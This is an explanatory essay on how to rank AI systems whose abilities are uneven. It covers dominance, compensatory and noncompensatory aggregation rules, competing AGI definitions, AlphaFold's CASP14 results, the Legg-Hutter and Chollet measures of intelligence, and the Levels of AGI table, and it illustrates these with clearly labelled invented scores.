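# Weighting breadth against peak performance when ranking AI capability

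## Why uneven abilities need a rule before systems can be ranked

Researchers, companies and journalists routinely rank artificial intelligence (AI) systems by capability, using their test scores. This is easy enough when the systems all do the same job. If two chess programs play each other a few hundred times, the one that wins more is the better chess program. Ranking is harder when the systems do different things. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins better than any person can, but it does nothing else. An ordinary chat assistant drafts letters, tidies spreadsheets and answers questions about tax law, all moderately well. Even a complete set of test scores for both systems would not settle which is more capable.

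Arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI) face much the same difficulty. The term means an AI system with roughly the range and level of human cognitive ability, but more detailed definitions differ. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can stand in for a human mind in nearly any kind of operation. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the 2026 paper, independently coined the term again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition, as quoted in the 2026 paper, requires self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve new problems, but doesn't mention the human level. In practice, too, a system's range and level of ability may not match. The journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is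 imminent*, describes the pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (the text-generating systems behind chat assistants) as general but barely articulate.

A *domain* is one area of ability that testers score separately, such as mathematics or long-term memory. A system's *capability profile* is the list of its scores, one for each domain. Burnell and colleagues, for instance, divide human cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, they propose giving an AI system many tasks, giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and recording the percentage of those adults the system outperforms. These ten percentages make up the system's profile.

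A *jagged profile* has very high scores in some domains and very low scores in others. *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), gives a well-known example. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On ClockBench, a test of reading clocks with hands, the best model got 50.6% right, against 90.1% for humans (the full chapter, Stanford HAI (2026), gives 50.1%). These may be different models, so the contrast describes the field rather than any one system, and models released since early 2026 may well read clocks better. The general pattern is more robust. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scored AI systems across ten domains and found highly uneven profiles, with the inability to keep learning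 from one interaction to the next among the worst gaps.

### Three invented systems

The same three invented systems illustrate each ranking rule that follows. Their scores are also invented, with round and rather extreme numbers that make the effect of each rule easy to see. A score of 0 means no ability, and 100 means the level of a competent human.

| Domain | Specialist | Even assistant | Uneven system |
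|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | 500 | 40 | 100 |
| Writing | 0 | 40 | 120 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 40 | 150 |
| Operating a computer | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Remembering across sessions | 0 | 40 | 10 |

The specialist is an exaggerated version of AlphaFold. The even assistant can do everything to some degree, but less than half as well as a competent person; no real assistant is that uniform. The uneven system looks most like the large language models now in use, which write and calculate well, are worse at using a mouse and a screen, and remember little from one conversation to the next. If anything, its memory score of 10 is too high. Reynolds (2025) notes in *From Checklists to Clusters* that many models of the time could not retain new information across sessions and relied on long inputs or searches of an external store to imitate this ability.

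The tester's choice of scale determines how much better than a person a score of 500 is. For now, it matters only that a higher score is better within each row.

### Dominance, and where it gives out

Two systems can be ranked without further argument when one *dominates* the other. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the scores of systems A and B in domain i, A dominates B when it scores at least as high in every domain (aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i) and higher in at least one (aᵢ > bᵢ for some i). Anyone who accepts the scores and thinks that higher is better has to put A above B, whatever they care about.

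None of the three invented systems dominates another:

- **Specialist and even assistant.** The specialist leads on protein structure, 500 to 40. The even assistant leads on the other four domains, 40 to 0 each time.
- **Specialist and uneven system.** The specialist leads on protein structure, 500 to 100, and trails on everything else, though on memory only by 10 to 0.
- **Even assistant and uneven system.** The uneven system leads on protein structure, writing, mathematics and operating a computer. The even assistant leads on remembering across sessions, 40 to 10.

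Of the three pairs, the even assistant and the uneven system come closest to a clear ranking, and only the memory score prevents one. If the uneven system's memory score rose from 10 to 40, it would tie the even assistant on memory, lead on the other four abilities, and therefore dominate it. With the current scores, no system dominates another, so the scores alone don't rank any of the three.

Suppose two systems are equally likely to lead in any given domain, and the result in one domain doesn't affect the others. The chance that one of them leads in every domain is one in 16 with five domains and one in 512 with ten. So adding domains to get a fuller picture also makes it less likely that one system will lead in all of them, which would settle the ranking without a further rule.

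Similar AI systems tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight dimensions of ability for a group of AI systems and finds profiles of broadly the same shape at different heights. Semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings), language and social cognition are among the strongest dimensions for nearly all the systems, and planning actions and keeping track of objects are among the weakest. The two Gemini 3 models have the highest overall estimates. When profiles share a shape, the higher one scores at least as well on nearly every dimension, so most sensible ways of ranking them will agree. Rankings can disagree when the shapes differ, as they do between a language model and AlphaFold, or between either of them and a person.

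Measurement noise can also easily break dominance, because the weaker system only has to score one point higher in a single domain. Burnell and colleagues list several sources of such noise: poorly made tasks, tests that fail to isolate the ability they are meant to measure, and the randomness of generative systems, which can give very different results when they repeat the same task.

Their framework comes close to a dominance test at the top end. Its most demanding example pattern is a system at the 99th percentile of the human sample in all ten faculties. Even this system may not dominate 99% of the sample, because up to 1% could outscore it in each faculty. If these were different people each time, up to a tenth of the sample could beat it at something. Burnell and colleagues mention a stronger requirement, a score at or above the best human in the sample on every faculty, and note that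 the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. A system that met this requirement would outrank everyone in the sample, with no need to decide which faculties matter more. No such system figures in today's disputes, which are about systems that are weak in some faculties.

### What a rule adds

An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns profiles into a single score, an order or a yes/no verdict. Examples include taking the average and requiring a pass mark in every domain. Any such rule adds a judgment about how much one ability is worth against another. To rank the specialist above the even assistant, a person must hold that 460 extra points in protein structure outweigh a 40-point deficit in each of four other domains. To rank the uneven system above the even assistant, they must hold that its large leads in writing and mathematics, and its smaller ones elsewhere, outweigh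 a 30-point deficit in memory. Most people would probably accept the trade for the uneven system, unless they needed an assistant that remembered instructions from the previous week.

Experiments can inform how much protein structure prediction should count relative to memory, but they can't settle it. Researchers could study how often real work requires each ability, or whether a system without memory fails at jobs that seem not to need it. Someone would still have to decide that frequency in real work is what matters. A structural biologist who needs one protein structure would lose nothing by choosing the specialist system, but an office manager would have no use for it. Each can rank systems well for their own purpose, and the difficulty comes from trying to rank systems by general capability.

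One response is to give up that wish. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural. In her view, different problems call for different abilities, and those abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, and for the same reason are poor long-term planners. Someone who agrees could publish only the profile. Burnell and colleagues do roughly this, since their protocol produces a profile rather than a single number.

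A profile of separate faculties seems a sound way to describe a system, but it still requires aggregation. Burnell and colleagues point out that each faculty needs an overall score, which a tester must compute from many tasks, and that there are many ways to do so. Every row in a profile therefore depends on a rule for combining task scores. Anyone who has to give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a system is AGI or whether a law applies to it, needs a further rule to get from the profile to that answer.

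The most important difference between rules is whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. If a university course averages an essay and an exam, a superb essay can make up for a poor exam. This is a *compensatory rule*. If a driving licence requires candidates to pass both a theory test and a road test, a perfect theory score does not help a candidate who fails the road test. This is a *noncompensatory rule*, under which strengths elsewhere cannot make up for some weaknesses. Reynolds applies the question to AI with the example of a system that scores 90% on processing speed and 0% on storing long-term memories. Under equal weights, its speed still earns it credit towards AGI, but he doubts that a system unable to retain anything new deserves to be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) takes this concern further, arguing that compensatory scoring has led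 people to overestimate how general current systems are.

### What depends on the ranking

The choice of rule matters beyond specialist circles, partly because it affects whether AI counts as having reached AGI. Musser writes that AI reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions but still lacks essential faculties by others. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that when prominent executives said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, they named no definition, test or threshold.

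A dispute two months later closely resembled the AlphaFold puzzle. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's model. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for machine-checkable mathematics, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* reported that Musk then announced that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that cars still could not drive themselves under all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that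 no robot came close to what an untrained eight-year-old can do.

Musk was judging by the highest score and LeCun by the low ones, though neither disputed the proof. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that some people who answered LeCun did dispute his facts, saying that superhuman self-driving cars were already carrying passengers. Better data on accidents could in principle settle that dispute about a score. It would not settle the disagreement between Musk and LeCun, which is about how far a peak in mathematics can make up for weakness in ordinary physical tasks. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability that proved the hypothesis may not carry over far beyond mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to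 plan a wedding. Nobody yet knows whether the ability will carry over, but if it did, the low scores would soon rise and the choice of rule would matter less.

Contracts have also depended on whether a system counts as AGI. For years, a clause in an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built AGI. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), the clause defined AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The word "most" is an incomplete aggregation rule because it leaves open whether to count jobs, hours or wages, so a lawyer could have argued either way about a system with uneven abilities. The companies had already softened the clause in an October renegotiation that preserved Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property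 until 2032. They scrapped it in April 2026, along with the independent panel that was to declare when AGI had arrived, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026). Microsoft's licence now runs to 2032 however far the technology advances. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company had given up exclusivity in return for certainty.

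Governments cannot easily drop the term AGI, because some official strategies and policies refer to it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that varying definitions could change how those policies apply. Pei Wang of Temple University thought it impossible to write a regulation that fits all the definitions. The choice of definition could affect which systems a law covers and who is responsible for what they do. A law that covered only systems at human level in every area would miss a specialist system, however dangerous its one skill, while a law based only on a system's highest score would cover the specialist and exclude an assistant with even abilities.

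Forecasts are loose in the same way. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Because he listed abilities, a critic can at least ask whether a machine must have all of them or only a good part. At a conference in October 2026 Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, while noting that models already superhuman in some fields still struggled with tasks that people find simple. NDTV's report on his remarks adds that there is no agreed threshold for AGI or superintelligence. Two forecasters who expect the same scores in 2028 can therefore give different dates for AGI, and a reader who sees only the dates will think they disagree about how fast AI is improving.

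## What AlphaFold's result shows, and whether one superhuman skill is intelligence

Whether AlphaFold should rank above a mediocre assistant depends partly on how high its one exceptional score is and whom it beats, and the evidence on both is unusually clear.

### The blind test of 2020

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which helps explain what the protein does. Laboratories can take months or years to determine one protein's shape by experiment. Predicting the shape from the amino acid sequence alone had been an open problem for more than 50 years when DeepMind entered AlphaFold in the 14th Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP14), which ran from May to July 2020.

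CASP has taken place every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released, or are about to solve. They send entrants only the amino acid sequences and, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, typically allow three weeks for predictions. Entrants therefore cannot have trained on the answers. Some targets resemble a protein of known structure, while others have no detectable relative and are much harder to predict. The organisers look for targets that strain current methods, so even the easier ones tend to be harder than a newly solved protein picked at random.

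*Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains the main accuracy measure, GDT_TS, which is based on the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid. It is the average of the percentages of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. A prediction with 50% of its atoms within 1 Å, 70% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å would score 77.5. To rank the entrants, CASP converts each result into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average entry, and adds up the z-scores. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives AlphaFold's total as 244.0, against 92.1 for the best of the 145 other entries, from a group listed as BAKER.

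A z-score depends on the other entrants, though, so stronger rivals would have lowered AlphaFold's total even if its predictions had been the same. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), DeepMind's own account of the system, also reports the error as a distance. For the protein's backbone, AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 Å, and the next best method's was 2.8 Å. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide, so AlphaFold's typical backbone error was less than the width of an atom. With the side chains included, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å.

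The CASP14 comparison covered only 87 protein domains (separately folding parts), so Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold on 3,144 protein chains whose structures became public after its training data ended, excluding those with a close relative in the training set. The median backbone error was 1.46 Å, somewhat higher than in the contest, but whole chains are harder to predict than single domains. AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is, and these estimates track the true accuracy fairly well.

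The system that won in 2020 was a second version, with a completely different design from the one DeepMind had entered two years earlier. AlphaFold-Multimer (2021) predicts how several protein chains fit together, and AlphaFold 3 (2024) also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. In a profile with one row for protein structure and another for writing, all of this progress falls in the protein row.

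### Whom AlphaFold beat

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls AlphaFold superhuman because it predicts structures more accurately than "the most capable scientists". It follows *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which puts AlphaFold in the top performance class of its Levels of AGI table. However, CASP did not test a sample of people, so the comparison with scientists needs explanation.

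Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question. Hardly anyone can work out a protein's shape by thought alone, so for this skill the comparison group is research teams with software. CASP includes such teams as "human groups", whose members may step in and use their judgment, and separates them from automatic programs called servers. A virology paper, *Structural Models for Roseolovirus U20 And U21*, notes that AlphaFold dramatically outperformed both the human-assisted and the purely computational approaches. The human-assisted approaches are a demanding baseline, probably more demanding than any expert working without a computer.

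Compared with laboratories, AlphaFold's advantage is speed. Jumper and colleagues describe its accuracy as competitive with experiment in a majority of cases. But CASP scores predictions by how closely they match laboratory structures, so it could not have shown that AlphaFold was more accurate than experiment, even if that were true.

None of this yields a figure like the invented specialist's 500. If the scale is based on what unaided people can do, a competent human scores roughly zero and "five times human level" has no meaning. If it is based on laboratory structures, AlphaFold scores somewhere near 100. CASP does support a ranking, in which AlphaFold beat every other entrant, including the expert teams, by a wide margin.

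### Scoring an agent in every possible environment

Two researchers had set out a general reason for ranking such a system low more than a decade earlier. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal idea drawn from many older definitions: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

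The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, which can be any procedure that chooses its next action from what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, that responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe, with the condition that the total reward in each never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
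- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, or the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Every extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is best. They note that intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Anyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

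If the specialist earns the full reward of 1 in a single environment with a complexity of 20 bits, and nothing anywhere else, its universal intelligence is 2^(−20), or about one millionth. If the even assistant earns only 0.4 in an environment of 3 bits, that result alone contributes 0.4 × 2^(−3) = 0.05, about 50,000 times as much. These complexities are invented, and nobody knows the true figure for protein structure. But since the reward in any environment is capped at 1, the specialist cannot make up the difference by improving at its speciality.

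Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It does extremely well in one environment, which carries a small weight, and badly in the rest, so its universal intelligence is "very low". They add that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. They rank Deep Blue below a very crude learning program that keeps a table of what it has observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten the program repeats the action that has brought the most reward, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it can pick up simple regularities in almost any environment.

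AlphaFold seems to fit the argument at least as well as Deep Blue, because it turns sequences into coordinates and does not adjust to rewards. The argument about the assistant is probably right but less certain, because a score of 40 on human tasks such as writing isn't the same as success in millions of tiny artificial games. One of Legg and Hutter's games rewards the player for doing the opposite of its previous move, a pattern a chat assistant would presumably notice.

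No program can compute K exactly, so nobody can calculate an agent's score from the formula. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter suggest generating random environments and testing the agent on a sample of them. They concede that they do not know how well humans would do, since much of the brain specialises in processing sensory input and some machine learning algorithms might outscore people. That possibility should trouble anyone who wants AGI to mean human-level ability.

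The ranking can also change with the reference computer. An engineer could design one on which "predict protein structures" is a built-in instruction and so takes very few bits, which would give AlphaFold's one environment a large weight. Legg and Hutter would rule out such contrived machines by limiting the reference computer's complexity, though they admit that no elegant solution exists. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that justifies the weights. Even without Occam's razor, AlphaFold would score poorly under any weighting spread widely across environments, and would need one that heavily favors biology to score well.

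### Skill that designers can buy

Under Legg and Hutter's rule, a system that succeeds only in its own field loses because it fails everywhere else. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, goes further and doubts that the success itself is evidence of intelligence. He argues that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge of the task or supplying enormous amounts of training data.

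His simplest illustration is a lookup table that stores situations from a video game, each with a good response, and answers any new situation with the response to the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations it will play very well, although it has hardly any ability to deal with novelty. A more realistic example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 through 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It also could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

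Chollet thinks people are right to infer general ability from skill when they judge each other. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that would also serve for other things. A chess program may have none of those abilities. The intelligence behind its play belongs to the engineers who wrote it, and the program itself has none.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. For a given task, the quantity he cares about is roughly

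skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information a system has before it starts learning a task, and experience is the relevant new information it gets while learning. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a good solution has to differ from the simplest behaviour that would have worked on the training examples. The full formula averages this quantity over the courses of training the system might go through, then over a range of tasks, weighting each by its value. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

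By this standard, AlphaFold seems to have needed a lot of prior knowledge and data to reach its skill. Its designers built geometric, physical and evolutionary knowledge into the network. For example, part of the network is designed to make the distances between any three amino acids consistent with each other, as they must be in real space. The network trained on structures of around 100,000 different proteins, which had taken decades of laboratory work to determine. Jumper and colleagues then used an earlier copy of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 further sequences, and added the most reliable predictions to the training data for a new copy.

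AlphaFold is much better than a lookup table because it predicts accurately even when no similar structure is known. Its success is an impressive example of what Chollet calls local generalisation, the handling of new cases within a known kind of task. But what matters to him is generalisation to unfamiliar kinds of task.

A chat assistant with many moderate skills does not necessarily show more intelligence than a system with one superhuman skill, because the assistant's skills may also come from the vast quantities of text it was trained on. Chollet makes a similar point about tests that cover many tasks. If developers know the tasks in advance, adding more tasks still measures skills. To address this, he created ARC, a set of visual puzzles meant to be new to both the system and its developers, and its later versions figure in disputes over AGI. The better argument for the assistant is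 that a user can describe a new task in a conversation, give two or three examples, and often get a passable attempt.

Critics object to the definition for different reasons. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that such a broad concept can be reduced to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cautions that a benchmark built on one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class. Morris and colleagues reject the approach in principle because they want definitions of AGI to concern what a system can do, not how it does it. On their view, the size of AlphaFold's training set is irrelevant to its rating.

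Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when people only want one task done, as structural biologists do with protein structure prediction. But he denies that a high score on one task is evidence of ability on others, and DeepMind has given no reason to think AlphaFold is an exception.

### The case for the specialist

AlphaFold gave biologists protein structures they badly needed. Around the time of its release, only 35% of human proteins had any entry in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, and many of those entries covered only a fragment, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. Predictions now cover the proteins of 48 organisms, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, which also notes that Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the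 work. A thousand assistants that each know a little biochemistry would not have produced those structures. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) makes the more general claim that AI with broad but middling ability struggles to produce high value, though it offers this as a judgment rather than a measurement.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues for dropping generality as a goal. LeCun, who disputed Musk's claim about superintelligence, is one of its four authors. The paper denies that even people are general. It argues that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is good only by human standards, since ordinary computers now play far better. Humans evolved to be good at what mattered for survival, and they feel general because they cannot see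 which abilities they lack.

The paper argues for specialists on both theoretical and practical grounds. The "no free lunch" theorem implies that no learning method is best for every problem, so a method gains on some problems by fitting them closely. In practice, training one network on many tasks can make it worse at each, because the tasks compete for its limited capacity. AlphaFold is the paper's main example of what concentrating on one goal can achieve. The paper predicts that a system built to fold both proteins and laundry would fold proteins less well than a protein specialist, unless it developed specialised parts inside itself.

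Hassabis, who runs the company that built AlphaFold, says the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Musk has sided with him. They argue that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

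Even if both sides are right about the brain, that does not settle what AI developers should build. The theorem is weaker support than it looks because it gives every possible problem equal weight, and Chollet had already observed that the problems people actually meet are a special selection. Those problems may share a lot of structure, in which case learning one could help with another. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that this happens, but experiments are needed to show how often. Their prediction about proteins and laundry is an expectation rather than an experimental result.

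The proposed goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, favours AlphaFold less than the paper's argument for specialists suggests. A system has it if it can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. The measure is how fast the system learns new skills, and AlphaFold learns none. So although the paper recommends building specialists like AlphaFold, its measure would rank a quick learner above any one of them, as Chollet's would. The paper also doesn't specify which tasks count as useful, which would have to be settled before ranking two specialists in different fields.

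### What counts as one system

When a job needs several specialist systems, Goldfeder and colleagues would combine them into a larger system with carefully engineered coordination rather than leave them disconnected. A chat assistant could be the coordinator. If an assistant with even skills across tasks had permission to run AlphaFold, a user who typed in a sequence would get back a structure as good as AlphaFold's.

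On paper, this removes the puzzle entirely. The invented scores show how:

| What the tester ranks | Protein structure | Each of the other four domains | Dominates the specialist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even assistant alone | 40 | 40 | No |
| Even assistant that always calls the specialist correctly | 500 | 40 | Yes |
| Even assistant that spoils one call in ten | 450 | 40 | No |
| Competent person who uses the specialist | 500 | 100 | Yes |

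An assistant that makes perfect use of the specialist matches it on proteins and beats it on everything else, so ranking the two doesn't require an aggregation rule. The third row assumes that a call the assistant mishandles scores zero. A weak assistant might well paste in the wrong sequence, or fail to notice that AlphaFold marked part of a prediction as unreliable, and then the specialist still leads on proteins.

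The last row makes it hard to credit the assistant with a superhuman skill, because a biologist can run AlphaFold too. If tools count for the assistant, they should also count for the person it is compared with, and then the two tie on protein structure.

Legg and Hutter's definition places no limits on what goes on inside an agent, so the assistant and its tool count as one agent if they act as one. The tool would add very little to the agent's score, because the gain comes from one complex environment. Under Chollet's definition, the assistant would gain skill but practically no intelligence. The tool is part of what the assistant starts with, so the assistant's priors for protein structure are close to complete and the remaining generalisation difficulty is close to zero, which makes the product close to zero too. If the assistant had instead worked out for itself that it needed such a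 program, found one and learned to run it, it would get a little credit for learning to use AlphaFold, but none for folding proteins.

Ranking models without their tools would change AlphaFold's score as well as the assistant's. AlphaFold's network needs the sequences of related proteins as input, and separate software has to search databases to find them. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* mentions that DeepMind's entry at CASP14 competed as a human group, so the official winner was a team with a program. For one very long target, Jumper and colleagues show a prediction that they made after the contest "without intervention", which suggests that people intervened in the original.

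People already rate models together with their tools. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) has a table of AI types in which a "tooled and scaffolded" version of OpenAI's o3 possibly reaches expert level in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences. The scaffolding is the software around the model that gives it tasks and lets it act on its answers. Comparing this version's rating with a score for o3 alone would partly measure the effect of the scaffolding.

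If tools can count as part of a system, it's less clear where the system ends. Google DeepMind's catalogue includes a protein predictor, a Go player and a chat assistant, so taken together it is superhuman in several fields. Few people would call the catalogue an intelligent system, because nothing in it decides which program to use for a given problem. Some single models do send each query to a specialised part of their own network. A tester could check for this ability from outside by giving a system a mix of tasks without saying which domain each belongs to. An assistant with access to AlphaFold might pass. The catalogue would need a person to assign the tasks, so the result would partly measure that person's ability.

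## Rating breadth and depth on separate scales

AlphaFold has more depth than a chat assistant (it does its job better) but less breadth (it can do fewer jobs). Combining the two into a single score requires deciding how much breadth makes up for a lack of depth. Some researchers avoid that decision by rating breadth and depth separately. The best-known attempt is the Levels of AGI table by Morris and colleagues, which rates AlphaFold as superhuman.

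### A table with two columns

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine definitions of AGI and concluded that a good one needs both generality and performance. In 2023, for instance, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGI because they were so broad. Morris and colleagues disagreed, since a system that attempts mathematics but often gets it wrong is broad without being good enough. Their table has a row for each level of performance and a column each for narrow and general systems:

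| Level | Performance compared with people | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | – | Calculators, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None |
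| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

A narrow system performs a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks such as learning new skills. Morris and colleagues call their placements of systems approximate because there is no standard benchmark. The leading language models of 2023 appear twice, at Level 1 in the general column and at Level 2 in the narrow column for some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding.

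AlphaFold is therefore at Level 5 narrow and the 2023 chatbots are at Level 1 general. The table ranks neither above the other, because AlphaFold has the higher level and the chatbots are more general. This is the dominance problem again, with two dimensions instead of five. Without Level 0, the table has ten cells, which form 45 pairs. If generality counts as an advantage, dominance orders 35 of the pairs. In the other ten, the narrow system has the higher level, and the gap in level is largest between AlphaFold and the chatbots.

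Adding steps to the breadth scale would make the description more exact but the ranking less complete. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts a criticism by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who object to treating generality as either "narrow" or "general" and propose five degrees of it, based on how many tasks an AI agent has mastered. Crossing five degrees of breadth with five levels of performance would give 25 cells and 300 pairs. Ranking by dominance would leave 100 of those pairs unordered, or a third, up from two ninths with two degrees of breadth.

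Morris and colleagues come nearest to comparing the columns when they discuss how people might work with AI. They describe six levels of autonomy, from a person doing everything to an AI acting alone, and predict which systems would make each level possible or likely. For example, they think either a Level 3 narrow system or a Level 1 general one would make people likely to use AI as a consultant, which takes on a substantial role only when someone asks. A lower rating is enough for the general system because its abilities are uneven and may reach Level 2 or 3 on some tasks.

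One step below full autonomy, the AI leads and a person guides it, for example in protein folding. Morris and colleagues think a Level 4 narrow system could allow this arrangement, while a Level 1 general system might allow at most collaboration between equals. On these predictions, AlphaFold ranks above the 2023 chatbots, but Morris and colleagues reserve full autonomy for general systems at Levels 4 and 5. The predictions concern suitable ways of working with a system, so they are weak evidence about which system is more capable overall.

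### How many tasks are "most"?

The general column needs its own rule for combining scores, because a general system has many scores but gets only one level. To earn a level, a system must perform at that level or better on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 the leading chatbots were Competent at some tasks but Emerging at most, including mathematics, so their overall level was Emerging.

Morris and colleagues leave the share of tasks that counts as "most" as an open research question. They expect "a very high percentage" that will "probably not be 100%", because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. Elsewhere they suggest different thresholds. They write that a system that passes "the majority" of a future benchmark can count as general for practical purposes, but also that a critic can show a system is not an AGI at a given level just by identifying tasks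 that people can typically do and the system can't. Read strictly, the second test comes close to requiring 100%.

Whatever the percentage, the rule sets the level by a quantile of the system's scores. If "most" means 80% of five domains, the system must reach the level in four of them, so its fourth-highest score decides the level. In general, with n domains and a required share q, the deciding score is number q × n from the top, rounded up. If the requirement is 100%, the lowest score decides.

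For the three invented systems, suppose that Competent starts at 100, the level of a competent human, and Emerging at 30. (Any starting point for Emerging above 10 and up to 40 gives the same results.)

| Required share of domains | Deciding score | Uneven system | Even assistant | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Third-highest | 100, Competent | 40, Emerging | 0, no level |
| 80% | Fourth-highest | 60, Emerging | 40, Emerging | 0, no level |
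| 100% | Lowest | 10, no level | 40, Emerging | 0, no level |

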